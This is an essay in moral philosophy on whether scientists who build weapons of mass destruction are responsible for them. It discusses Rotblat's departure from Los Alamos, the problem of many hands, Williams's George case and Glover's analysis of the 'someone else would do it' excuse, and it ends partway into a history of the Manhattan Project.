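# The moral responsibility of scientists who work on weapons of mass destruction

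## What it means to be responsible for a weapon that thousands of people built

Scientists made possible the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that governments class as weapons of mass destruction. Since the 1940s physicists, philosophers and lawyers have argued over what those scientists must answer for, and whether any of them could have changed the outcome by refusing. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, refused to keep working on the atomic bomb. He had worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. When it became evident that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. His colleagues finished the bomb without him and tested it in July 1945. Within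 a month, the United States had dropped two on Japan.

Whether Rotblat was responsible for Hiroshima, and whether the colleagues who stayed were more responsible than he was, depends a good deal on what "responsible" means.

### Cause, blame and duty

People are causally responsible for an outcome if what they did helped to bring it about, but that alone does not make them morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is far from obvious that anyone should blame them. Rotblat's work in 1944 remained part of the project after he left, so leaving did not remove whatever causal responsibility he had.

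To blame someone is to judge that they did wrong and that it is fair to hold it against them. Someone can also deserve blame without having caused harm. A chemist who spends ten years on a nerve agent that never works has killed nobody but may still have done wrong.

Some duties continue after the work is done. Philosophers call this forward-looking or remedial responsibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) describes it as a matter of what we can expect someone to do now to repair a harm and prevent another. It need not involve blame. Writers disagree about whether the duty falls on those who caused the harm or those best able to prevent the next one. With weapons scientists these are usually the same people, since whoever helped to design a bomb also understands it better than almost anyone else. Rotblat moved his research into medicine after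 the war and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from many countries met to discuss the nuclear danger.

The makers of the bomb disagreed about these duties before anyone had used it. According to the Online Ethics Center, the physicist Leo Szilard argued that developing the weapon gave them a special responsibility to advise on its use, while J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, replied that scientists had no special expertise in such matters. Oppenheimer's reply is a fair objection to any claim to authority, but it is weaker against a duty to inform, because the officials deciding on its use needed to know things about the weapon that only its makers could tell them.

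### Knowledge, control and a reasonable alternative

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Many treat having an acceptable alternative as part of one of these conditions. In weapons work it is better to keep it separate, because a scientist can fully understand the work and control her own part in it, yet still face prison for quitting.

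Knowing enough to be responsible means being aware of the act itself, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives to it. Secrecy can limit all of this knowledge. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, many people on the project learned what they had been working on only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. A machine operator in that position has about as good an excuse as anyone could have. The physicists at Los Alamos lacked that excuse because they knew they were building a bomb, though secrecy could still keep them from knowing the state of the enemy's programme and their own government's intentions. How far that excuses them depends on an unsettled dispute. Some philosophers hold that a person must have foreseen the particular kind of harm that occurred, while others hold that it is enough to have believed that somebody would or might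 come to harm. On the second view, not knowing the target does not excuse someone who knowingly builds a bomb.

Ignorance is also no excuse, or at least not a complete one, when it is the person's own fault. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, the philosopher Heather Douglas calls it negligent not to think about plausible unintended effects, and reckless to recognise them and do nothing. The philosopher John Forge makes a similar argument in a book that Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir review in *The Responsible Scientist*. Forge holds scientists responsible for what they intend, what they foresee, and what they were in a position to know. He rejects the defence that discoveries and their uses are unpredictable, pointing out that scientists who apply for patents have to foresee applications. He concedes that researchers can see where their work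 will lead only some of the time, but this matters little in weapons research, where the use is usually the reason the job exists.

It is harder to judge an employee whose superiors forbid questions. On a strict view held by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman and those who follow him, people are to blame for their ignorance only if they earlier failed to find out, knowing that this was wrong. By that standard it is hard to blame a technician who obeyed a rule against asking, but much easier to blame one who skipped a briefing because he suspected what he would hear and thought he ought to hear it.

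Dividing the work makes the condition of control harder to meet. One team purifies a metal, another shapes explosives, another runs calculations, and none of them decides whether to drop the result on a city. Each scientist still has a real choice about whether to contribute, but that is much less than control over the weapon.

As for alternatives, officials who plead that they had no choice rarely mean it literally. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses between the options he is given, and anyone judging him has to say which were realistically open. International law has a similar rule in the principles of the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, which a United Nations commission set down in 1950. Orders do not relieve a person of responsibility, "provided a moral choice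 was in fact possible to him" (quoted in Cassese, *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law*). The same principles make complicity in war crimes a crime in itself, though they do not list the building of a weapon as such. A tenured professor who can turn down a contract and a physicist whose government may arrest him for refusing both have a choice, but they risk such different things by refusing that it would be absurd to blame them equally for taking part.

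### Many hands

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 active workers at its peak, but people came and went constantly. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by the end of the war. On his graph, Los Alamos and its associated sites have a couple of thousand people at most.

So many people contribute in so many ways to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson, a political theorist, calls this the problem of many hands. The organisation can do something terrible even though no member's contribution seems decisive.

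Part of the trouble is the ordinary test of causation, under which an act causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. If this test is applied to half a million people one at a time, almost none of them counts as a cause. Thompson instead counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other act sufficient for the outcome. For example, if two chemists each make enough of an agent to fill the same shell, neither's work is necessary, because the other's is enough. But each chemist's work would have been necessary without the other's, so both count as causes under Thompson's test.

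Thompson also answers the excuse that someone else would have done it, which is called the replaceability argument when applied to weapons jobs. If the excuse clears the first person, it also clears every substitute, and nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. This is a good argument about blame, but it does not show that refusing would have done any good.

Responsibility is also easier to assign when the outcome is described precisely. We may be able to name those responsible for a detonator, a target list or a decision not to warn, even if we cannot name the person responsible for "the bomb". Braham and van Hees call this fragmented responsibility, where different people answer for different features of one result, and distinguish it from a responsibility void, where nobody answers for the result. Even so, Thompson thinks the sum of every individual fault can still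 fall short of the harm. His remedy is to appoint independent, well-informed overseers and hold them accountable for the organisation's design from then on. He admits that independence and inside knowledge conflict. Secrecy must make that conflict worse, since the only people cleared to look inside a weapons programme tend to belong to it.

Another response is to stop asking what difference each person made. The philosopher Christopher Kutz's Complicity Principle, as Pauer-Studer sets it out in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, holds that I am accountable for the wrong we do together when I take part in it intentionally, whatever difference my own part makes. Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, treats everyone who took part in the firebombing of Dresden as implicated in the firestorm. He also imagines Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings who works on a technology with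 likely military uses in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department. "I only work in the lab," she says. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she could not sincerely believe otherwise. Pauer-Studer thinks this second claim is too optimistic, because some people rationalise so well that they feel no strain. She asks instead whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent given the institution she works for, however comfortable Miriam is with it. On either account the scientists are still accountable, but the radio listeners of 1945 mostly are not, since they could not knowingly join in a purpose that nobody had told them about.

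The structural objection to all this is that money, institutions and rivalry between states decide what a weapons programme does, so one person's choice hardly alters it. A government that fears a rival's weapon will pay for its own and replace the workers who leave. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, about a fifth of the construction workforce turned over in an average month, and the plant was still built. Rivalry also affects how scientists themselves reason. Hans Bethe, a leading theorist of the bomb, opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds but later agreed to work on it because the Russians were going to have it, as Rotblat recounted in *Bomb parents wonder what they did wrong* (2000). Money is a less obvious influence. In 2021 the US Defense Department received $17 billion for science and technology research, twice the entire budget of the National Science Foundation,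 according to Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists' Moral and Ethical Responsibilities*. On this view, anyone who praises or blames individual researchers is studying the wrong thing. Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir criticise Forge on similar grounds, because his scientists deliberate as if nobody competed with them, hid information from them or gave them orders.

The Hanford figures, however, cover building workers, whom a programme can recruit by the thousand. They are weak evidence about a laboratory whose members have rare training and tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn from practice and colleagues and cannot get from documents alone. The British government scientist Solly Zuckerman, whom the *Scientific American* essay quotes, said that the technician, not the commander in the field, was at the heart of the arms race. That claim has to be assessed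 separately for each programme.

### Acting on conscience, and judging what came of it

A scientist with moral objections has several courses open, and they put very different pressure on a programme.

- Declining the work at the outset. The programme loses a recruit and may never learn why.
- Leaving after starting. This takes away a trained person, but it persuades nobody if the reasons stay secret, and security officers forbade Rotblat to discuss his.
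- Arguing inside, through memoranda, petitions or advice to officials. The objector keeps access and usually keeps contributing.
- Protesting in public, which can reach voters and legislators but may cost the protester any further hearing inside.
- Disclosing secrets, whether to the public or to another government. These are morally quite different acts, though the law may punish both.
- Refusing as a group. In 1995 Bethe urged scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction of every kind, and Rotblat took this as a call for a boycott. If enough people join, a group refusal removes the substitutes on whom the replaceability argument depends.

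Declining or leaving such work for moral reasons is called conscientious refusal, and it has some official standing. UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018) gives researchers the right to withdraw, on grounds of conscience, from projects that undermine human welfare, dignity or human rights, or that are "dual use" (having both beneficial and seriously harmful applications). It also gives them a right and a responsibility to report such concerns. Under the recommendation, employers should protect researchers from retribution. But it is a recommendation to governments, and institutions may depart from these terms if they specify the exceptions explicitly and narrowly, as a weapons laboratory presumably could.

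Judging a real case requires answering four questions: what the scientists knew, what they did, what happened next in the programme, and what would probably have happened otherwise. The first two bear mainly on blame, and historians can often answer them from letters and minutes. The third is a matter of record, but a programme that shrank after a protest may have shrunk to save money. Only the fourth, the counterfactual, bears directly on whether the act of conscience changed anything, and its answer is always an estimate. The estimate is better when evidence constrains it, such as a rival team working on the same problem, a vacancy that stayed open, or a record of what worried the officials who made the decision.

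Stopping a weapons programme is very hard, but scientists may affect it in other ways. They may delay it, and a six-month delay can matter a great deal in the last year of a war but hardly at all in an arms race that runs for decades. They may redirect it towards a different weapon or a defensive purpose. Or they may leave the programme intact and try to change how the weapon is used. Many Manhattan Project scientists tried to do this because they wanted a demonstration explosion, perhaps over the Pacific, instead of an attack on a city.

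## An imagined case: the chemist offered a job in a weapons laboratory

Nobody can know for certain what would have happened in a real weapons programme if one of its scientists had refused to work on it. To avoid this problem, philosophers invent cases in which they stipulate the answer. The best known concerns a chemist called George and comes from Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism*, in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Bernard Williams attacks it. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that leads to the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally.

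George has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. His poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological warfare. George says that he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare. The older man replies that he is not too keen on it himself, but that George's refusal will not make the laboratory go away. He also knows that the job will otherwise go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. He is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

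Williams thinks a utilitarian has to tell George to take the job, and has to find the answer obvious, because George's family would have an income and the research would go more slowly than if his rival took it. Williams thinks this advice is wrong.

### Negative responsibility and the integrity objection

The utilitarian answer depends on a doctrine that Williams calls negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, it makes no moral difference whether I bring about an outcome myself or let someone else bring it about. If I know that things will turn out worse unless I act, and I choose not to act, I am as responsible for the worse outcome as if I had produced it myself. George knows that the rival will do more of the research than he would, so by this doctrine he is responsible for the extra research if he refuses the job.

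Williams admits that this doctrine has a high-minded appeal, because people who accept it can never excuse themselves by saying that the harm was somebody else's doing. A second case shows more clearly what he thinks it leaves out. Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, walks into a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to release nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Those deaths would follow from Jim's refusal, but Jim would not have made Pedro shoot. Pedro, like the rival chemist, has aims of his own, and Jim's refusal would only leave him free to pursue them.

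The integrity objection starts from the fact that people identify much more deeply with some of their aims than with others. Williams calls the deepest ones commitments. They may be to a person, a career or a cause, such as the abolition of chemical and biological warfare, which is one of his own examples. A utilitarian adviser will weigh the satisfaction George gets from living by this commitment against everyone else's satisfactions, find it outweighed and tell him to put the commitment aside. Williams finds this absurd when a person has built his life around the commitment. What George ought to do would then depend on his rival's temperament, so that he should refuse the job if the rival were lazy but should make chemical weapons because the rival is keen. Williams calls the demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". By integrity he means wholeness, the connection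 between what a person believes and what he does.

Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, so he is not arguing that people may always refuse to take part in something they think is wrong. He does not fully explain why George's case is different. But he does ask how far an objection to killing people is simply an objection to their being killed, and George could ask himself a similar question about chemical weapons. If he objects to their existence, he ought to want the slower chemist in the post, and that is him. If he objects to making them, his rival's zeal is a much weaker reason for him to start. Most people who oppose such weapons presumably have both objections and have never needed to separate them, because refusing the work seems to satisfy both.

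### Utilitarian replies

Some utilitarians try to avoid the awkward advice by counting further consequences, such as that George might be so miserable in the laboratory that his family gains nothing. Williams does not think they can consistently say this. If taking the job is right, George's guilt is a mistake, and a utilitarian should give it no more weight than the discomfort that a prejudiced majority feels at the sight of a harmless minority. Williams also does not expect George's example to influence other people, because George is an unknown graduate and other chemists have probably made up their minds already.

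A better reply is that taking the job could destroy a valuable commitment. Someone who firmly opposes chemical weapons may vote, march and argue against them for forty years. If a salary and new colleagues would wear that opposition away, taking the job would also mean losing everything he would otherwise have done against the weapons. This makes refusal right in more cases than Williams allows. It does not answer his objection, though, because George would still be keeping his commitment only for as long as doing so had better consequences overall.

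In his doctoral thesis, *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, Nikhil Venkatesh defends utilitarianism but largely concedes the point. He reads the integrity objection as a claim about psychology. Someone with a commitment gives it special weight because it is his own, and does not treat it as something to trade away. A utilitarian has to see his own projects impartially and be ready to drop any of them, so nobody can fully accept utilitarianism and also have commitments in Williams's sense. Venkatesh concludes that we should give up such commitments, partly because every project depends on the labour of countless other people. George could still oppose chemical weapons, but he would have to be willing to act against that opposition when other people's lives depended on it.

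Venkatesh thinks George's case also raises a separate problem for utilitarians, which he calls pre-emption. George would be doing something harmful, but if he refused, somebody else would probably step in and do something at least as bad. It would be best if nobody did the work, yet each chemist may find that his own refusal would make no difference or would make things worse. Conscientious utilitarians could therefore fill every post in the laboratory, each taking the job to keep out someone worse. Venkatesh distinguishes this from cases where other people will produce the harm whatever one person does, since the rival takes the post only because George does not. He thinks competitive markets constantly produce cases of pre-emption. For example, a factory owner who improves conditions may lose his orders to one who does not.

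Venkatesh's solution is to apply utilitarianism to groups as well as to individuals. If chemists could stop the research by refusing together, they may be doing wrong as a group by staffing the laboratory, even when the calculation favours George taking the job. This gives utilitarians an objection to the laboratory, but it is less clear that it helps George decide. He cannot refuse on behalf of his profession, and unemployed chemists who have never met can hardly decide anything as a group. Venkatesh defends a view of group agency that draws on Marx's work on class. Anyone who thinks this view counts too many groups as agents will say that the chemists must organise before they can have duties together, and that George's own duty is to help organise them.

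### Glover on the excuse that someone else will do it

Jonathan Glover's *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a paper he published in English in 1975, begins with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better not to develop them, but says, truthfully, that if he does not do the work someone else will. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern artificial intelligence, has consoled himself with the same thought. Glover points out that this would excuse almost any act, since somebody will always take the job of hired killer or police torturer. But because he judges acts by their consequences, the excuse is hard for him to dismiss.

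He distinguishes the claim that what I do makes only a small difference from the claim that it makes none, which people tend to confuse. A difference often looks small only because the problem is so big. Saving one person barely changes a famine, but in any other setting we would think saving a life important.

For effects that really are tiny, Glover distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An absolute threshold is a sharp line between outcomes. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, her opponent loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and a vote affects who wins only if it affects which side of that line he falls on. A discrimination threshold is the point at which people can notice a change. If someone runs an electric heater during a power shortage, the whole community may be without electricity for an extra hundredth of a second. Nobody can notice that, but the loss is real, and the blackout gets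 longer as more people do the same.

Glover shows why such losses matter with a story about bandits. A hundred armed, hungry bandits raid a village where a hundred unarmed villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. By the following week the bandits have moral doubts, but one reassures the rest that the pleasure of eating a single bean is too slight for anyone to notice. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so they tie up the villagers and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. They leave "pleased to have done no harm", in Glover's words, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), but they have taken all 10,000 beans, as they did before, and every villager goes hungry.

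Anyone who thinks the second raid was as bad as the first has reason to accept what Glover calls the principle of divisibility. Where harm is a matter of degree, an act whose harm is too small to notice counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm, not as zero. If a hundred acts like mine make a noticeable difference, I have caused a hundredth of it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, applies this to the bandits and finds each answerable for a hundred beans, or one villager's lunch. Glover is inclined to make an exception where the small acts never add up to anything noticeable, as when only one person in the country ignores an appeal to save electricity.

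Weapons work can involve both kinds of threshold. A stockpile grows gradually, and under the principle of divisibility a technician who fills one shell in ten thousand has a ten-thousandth share in the harm the shells do. A working design is more like an election, because the weapon either works or doesn't, and some of the people who worked on it may have made no difference to the outcome. But the principle does not answer the older chemist. Each bandit took beans that would otherwise have stayed on the plates. If a reserve bandit had been ready to take whatever each one left, no bandit could have saved anyone's lunch by holding back.

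People often respond to that sort of excuse by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doubts that this helps, for a reason he takes from the philosopher David Lyons. A fair description of the scientist's choice has to include the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. Asking what would happen if everyone in exactly that position accepted therefore gives the same answer as asking about the scientist alone. We can get a different answer by ignoring how other people will behave, but that is dangerous, because a state in a balance of terror that reasoned this way might disarm alone and be destroyed.

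Glover thinks that fairness does not defeat the excuse either. A man who stops helping to push a car uphill makes the others push harder, but staying at home on election day does not make voting harder for anyone. The Pomona notes point out that people who care about fairness may think it matters even when nobody bears an extra burden. Such people might have a complaint against George if other chemists had turned down the same post and gone without a salary, because he would be benefiting from those chemists' scruples.

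Glover finds side effects a more promising reason to refuse. A scientist who turns the job down can look for useful research, which the other applicants may not care about. He can campaign against weapons work without looking like a hypocrite. His refusal may also slightly lower the standing of such work among his colleagues, whereas a rejected applicant would probably just complain about the shortage of jobs.

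Glover uses the word "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves. For example, when fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer want to buy it. Refusals could work the same way if each one made the next a little easier, until laboratories had trouble recruiting. Nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go. Glover thinks a rational person should still allow for the chance of one, and that, by the principle of divisibility, each contributor has a share in its effects.

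In ordinary circumstances these considerations make a good case against taking the job, but there may be exceptions. Glover imagines a scientist very similar to George, with no influence, a large family, little money and hardly any prospect of other work. For him, accepting might be the better choice on balance.

Such a scientist might still want to refuse on principle. Glover names the principle after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. This is close to Williams's view, and Glover resists both. He does not think that people lose their integrity whenever they overrule a strong moral feeling. Someone may feel revulsion at experiments on animals, consider what they contribute to medicine, and decide that the first reaction was excessive. Moral feelings are also hard to tell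 apart from other feelings. An atheist with a religious upbringing, for example, may feel guilty for staying in bed on a Sunday. The Solzhenitsyn principle also depends on the claim that doing harm is worse than knowingly letting it happen, which Glover doubts.

He also suspects its followers of caring too much about their own virtue. In a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, a wicked old woman lies in a lake of fire. Her one good deed was to give a beggar an onion, so her guardian angel holds it out to her and begins to pull her clear. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away and says the onion is hers, and it breaks.

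Glover admires people who live by the principle, and he thinks Solzhenitsyn's own example did enough good in Russia to justify the risk. But we can admire someone's character and still think he made the wrong choice. If Jim says he cannot bring himself to shoot, he has a fine trait that has too strong a hold on him. If he says he has read Williams and must protect his integrity even if nineteen more people die, Glover thinks Jim deserves the comparison with the old woman.

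Glover concludes that we should accept the excuse when an act truly makes no difference and its side effects do not count against it. He adds at the end of the paper that we should sometimes keep quiet about having accepted it.

The onion story is unfair to George, who can refuse to make weapons because of what they do to people, without thinking about his own purity. But if that is his reason, Glover is right that he owes those people some answer about the rival, though he does not have to take the older chemist's word for what the rival would do.

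### An invented example with numbers

The older chemist is using the replaceability argument. William MacAskill illustrates it in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) with a charity worker called Sophie. She would save ten lives a week, but the person hired in her place would save nine, so her taking the job saves only one more. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. If a petrochemical company would fill an engineering post anyway, he argues, Sophie makes people worse off by taking it only if she would cause more pollution than her replacement. He classes this job and arms-industry jobs as "morally controversial", and puts hit men and concentration-camp guards in a separate class of "reprehensible" careers. But hit men are replaceable too, so replaceability cannot be the difference between the two classes.

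Suppose, for illustration, that George would do 1 unit of harmful work in the job, that a replacement would do *r* units, and that the laboratory would fill the post with probability *p* if he declined. His refusal would then lead to *pr* units of harmful work on average instead of 1, a reduction of 1 − *pr*.

| Replacement's output (*r*) | Harmful work removed if *p* = 0.95 | Harmful work removed if *p* = 0.6 |
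|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.24 | +0.52 |
| 1.0 | +0.05 | +0.40 |
| 1.2 | −0.14 | +0.28 |

If the replacement would do 20 per cent more than George, refusing makes things worse when the laboratory is almost sure to fill the post. When the chance is only 60 per cent, refusing reduces the expected harm by more than a quarter of a unit. Refusing makes no difference to the expected harm when *p* equals 1/*r*, about 0.83 here. If the replacement is no more productive than George, refusing can never make things worse. The older chemist's argument therefore works only if the laboratory is very likely to find someone and that person would do more harm than George.

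Neither is safe to assume. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) is partly an apology from a careers organisation that had promoted the argument and sometimes used it in partial defence of harmful jobs. It gives two reasons why people are less replaceable than they suppose. Employers often cannot find anyone else suitable at the same salary, and their first choice is usually better at the job than the next candidate. The second reason implies that *r* is normally below 1. George is an unusual case because he would get the job through an older man's influence, not by being the best applicant.

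The formula also assumes that the replacement arrives at once, which matters if the work is specialised. If George would have stayed for ten years, a vacancy of about fifteen months would cancel the harm done by his refusal, even with *p* at 0.95 and *r* at 1.2.

The formula also assumes that if George gets the post, the rival does no harm in whatever other job he has. But the rival might join another weapons laboratory. Let *k* be the chance that he does and that he fills a place there that would otherwise have stayed empty. Refusal then removes 1 − *pr*(1 − *k*). With the same figures for *p* and *r*, a *k* of one in eight is just enough to make refusal the better choice, and a *k* of one in two makes it better by 0.43. But the rival might instead have gone into vaccine research, in which case George's refusal would take him away from that work.

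The possibility of sabotage from within is a reason for George to take the job. If he works at half speed, he does 0.5 units of harm, less than the 0.72 that a keen replacement would do on average even when *p* is only 0.6. Glover considers a scientist who does just enough to avoid dismissal. He warns that constant deceit is hard to confine to one part of a life, and that a person who comes to despise himself may lose the self-respect on which the rest of his conduct depends. The plan could also fail in practice, because the older chemist already knows George's views and managers who notice slow work can replace him. George may also find the problems interesting and want to be good at solving them.

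The effect of his example is the hardest part to estimate. If his refusal persuades a second chemist to refuse, and the laboratory easily replaces that chemist with someone keener, the example has only made things worse. His example helps if refusals make posts harder to fill. In the invented case, one of Glover's spirals would involve enough people refusing to bring *p* down from 0.95 to below 0.83, after which every further refusal would remove some of the work.

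### Two views that do not depend on making a difference

Many people will feel that these sums are beside the point. 80,000 Hours observes that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong for another person to shoot the victim first.

Kutz's Complicity Principle can explain why. People are responsible, under this principle, for what they intentionally take part in, whatever difference they make. If George joins the laboratory and its weapons later kill people, he cannot defend himself by saying that the rival would have helped to kill them instead. The principle also correctly implies that each of the bandits is responsible for the robbery he took part in, even though reserves were ready to replace him.

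Kutz's view is less useful for deciding what to do. George might take the job to keep out a more dangerous man and accept a share of the blame, much as someone may break a promise for a good reason and still owe an apology. Kutz's view implies that George would be accountable for taking part, but not that he should have refused the job.

Kutz's account is harder to apply to sabotage. He ties accountability to the intention of taking part, but a George who works at half speed hopes that the project fails. Yet he draws the salary and produces some results, and the victims of those results could fairly hold them against him. We might say that he intends the work even if he does not share its purpose, and that this is enough to make him accountable. But then the laboratory's electricians are complicit too, and we need another reason to think their share is smaller. Complicity also requires a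 wrong, so if the weapon is justified, nobody is complicit in anything by building it.

John Forge argues in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* that a justification for designing a weapon may not last. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 rifle in 1946. Sixty years later he said that he was distressed to see it used against peaceful people, but that he calmed himself by remembering that he had invented it to protect his country. Forge replies that weapons research produces designs before it produces weapons. The rifles that North Vietnamese soldiers carried have presumably rusted away, but anyone with the materials and skills can still make new ones. Forge also gives the example of the atomic bomb, which Leo Szilard pressed for because he feared the Nazis. The design remained after their defeat.

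Forge considers how a researcher might try to escape this. She might say that she harms nobody by doing calculations. He replies with his means principle, that it is wrong to knowingly provide the means to do harm unless the harm is justified. He also rejects the defence that she works only on defensive weapons, because he thinks there are none. A missile shield can protect a country from attack, but it can also let that country strike first and then stop any missiles fired in return. Making weapons more precise does not excuse her either, because a bomb that can spare a hospital can also be aimed at one. Nor is she excused if she intends the weapons as a deterrent. After the Cold War, for example, American forces rearmed cruise missiles that had been deterring the Warsaw Pact and used them in the Gulf Wars.

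George could not escape the means principle by pointing to the rival, because the principle concerns what a person provides. The weaker step in Forge's argument is the inference that producing a design is wrong because the design will last a long time. A design that lasts long enough to be used by an aggressor may also be used by people resisting one, and Forge himself accepts, for the sake of argument, that the North Vietnamese were justified in using Kalashnikov's rifle. To show that the research is wrong, he needs some reason to expect that the bad uses will outweigh the good ones. That is uncertain for a rifle but much easier to argue for a biological weapon that kills civilians indiscriminately.

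Forge also makes an exception for scientists whose country faces an immediate threat of aggression. They may do weapons research, but they should do it as a collective that keeps the patents, licenses the design to the state only until the threat has passed, and sees that any remaining weapons are destroyed. He admits that this may sound utopian. It also fits badly with his own argument, since destroying the weapons would not destroy the design. And a country that waited for an immediate threat before starting might well finish too late, since the Manhattan Project took about three years even with enormous resources.

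### The case for taking part

George thinks the laboratory's work is wrong, so Williams never has to discuss the arguments for it. Many weapons scientists, however, think their work does good. This gives them a justification rather than an excuse, but the replaceability argument weakens it. If a deterrent saves lives but someone else would build it equally well, a scientist does little additional good by joining the programme.

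One reason for taking part is defence against a worse regime. If a brutal government may soon have a terrible weapon, scientists in the countries it threatens do not protect anyone by keeping their consciences clean. Rotblat went to Los Alamos because of this fear, and Forge agrees that an aggressor's threat to destroy someone's family, country and way of life is enough to justify doing harm. Refusal is also easiest in free countries, where scientists who refuse may lose their careers but seldom their lives. If they refuse and scientists under dictatorships cannot, the custom of refusing disarms the free countries. Refusing as a group solves the problem of replacements inside one country, but it makes this imbalance worse unless scientists on the other side also refuse.

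The argument depends on the threat being real, and the scientist may have to rely on officials for evidence of that. It also stops applying when the threat ends, which is why Rotblat thought he could leave.

Deterrence can justify weapons work even in peacetime. In *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research*, Paul Brown (1989), writing from the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California, argues that the purpose of the work is to avoid war. He says the country uses its nuclear weapons all the time, because their existence deters attack, and that each year without a major war between the superpowers is further evidence that this works. He thinks the underlying problem needs political and social solutions rather than technical ones, and that the weapons give people time to find them. Stopping research would also halt the work that makes existing weapons safer, more secure and better able to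 survive an attack, and negotiators rely on the same expertise for arms control. A country whose weapons can survive a first strike has less reason to fire them in a panic.

Peaceful years are weaker evidence for deterrence than Brown suggests, because we would also expect them if neither side wanted a war or if both were lucky. Brown accepts, following the political scientist Joseph Nye, that nuclear weapons deter only if there is some prospect of their use, and people who build them have to accept some responsibility for that risk. But those who refuse also take a risk. If deterrence is preventing a war, anyone who weakens it may share responsibility for the war that follows. To apply this reasoning to George's laboratory, someone would have to show that chemical and biological weapons deter attacks that a country's other forces do not.

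Another question is who should decide in a democracy. Brown points out that American voters had repeatedly supported a strong defence, that Congress set the laboratories' task by law every year, and that the protesters at Livermore's gates were a small minority. He concedes that this is "more of a populist than an ethical justification". Brown also quotes a better version of the argument from Bryan Hehir, a Catholic priest who helped write the American bishops' letter on nuclear war. Hehir expected laboratories to push for new technology because that is their purpose. He wanted political leaders to listen carefully and then decide on grounds that were not purely technical.

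The argument from elected government has force against scientists who refuse in order to stop a programme, because nobody elected them. The harder they are to replace, the more a refusal resembles a private veto over public policy, so the argument is strongest where refusing would make a difference. But a chemist who declines a job does not forbid the work. Voters can approve a programme without gaining a right to his labour, and the government is still free to persuade him, pay him more or hire someone else. Voters also cannot approve a programme that is kept secret from them, and under a dictatorship the argument does not apply.

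Brown also claims that people inside a weapons laboratory can tell the government things it does not want to hear. In 1982 a presidential commission was looking for a way to base the new MX missile. Livermore's analysts had concluded that every suggested scheme was flawed, even though the laboratory was developing the missile's warhead. Charles Townes, the physicist who led the commission, wrote afterwards that the analysts had been willing to disagree plainly, while most industrial companies were cautious about contradicting Pentagon policy. Such candour could bring scientists into conflict with their managers. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapon design programme, wanted to write to senior policymakers to correct claims about an X-ray laser that he considered over-optimistic. His managers preferred that he brief them in person, and he resigned his position over it. Brown thinks Woodruff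 was right to be concerned.

Woodruff still supported research on the laser, however, and the analysts' colleagues went on developing the warhead. Woodruff and the analysts were objecting to bad plans and exaggerated claims from within a programme whose purpose they accepted. George would be arguing against the purpose itself, so his managers would have much less reason to listen.

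## Los Alamos and Chicago, 1943 to 1945: one departure, a petition and a poll

Many of the scientists who first pressed for an atomic bomb were refugees from Hitler. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian Jew, drafted the letter of 2 August 1939 in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany might build an atomic bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, Jewish refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235 would make a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Nagamiya (2026) traces the British programme to their memorandum and describes how the reports that followed it changed minds in Washington. German chemists had detected the first evidence of fission in late 1938, so it was easy to suppose that Germany was ahead.

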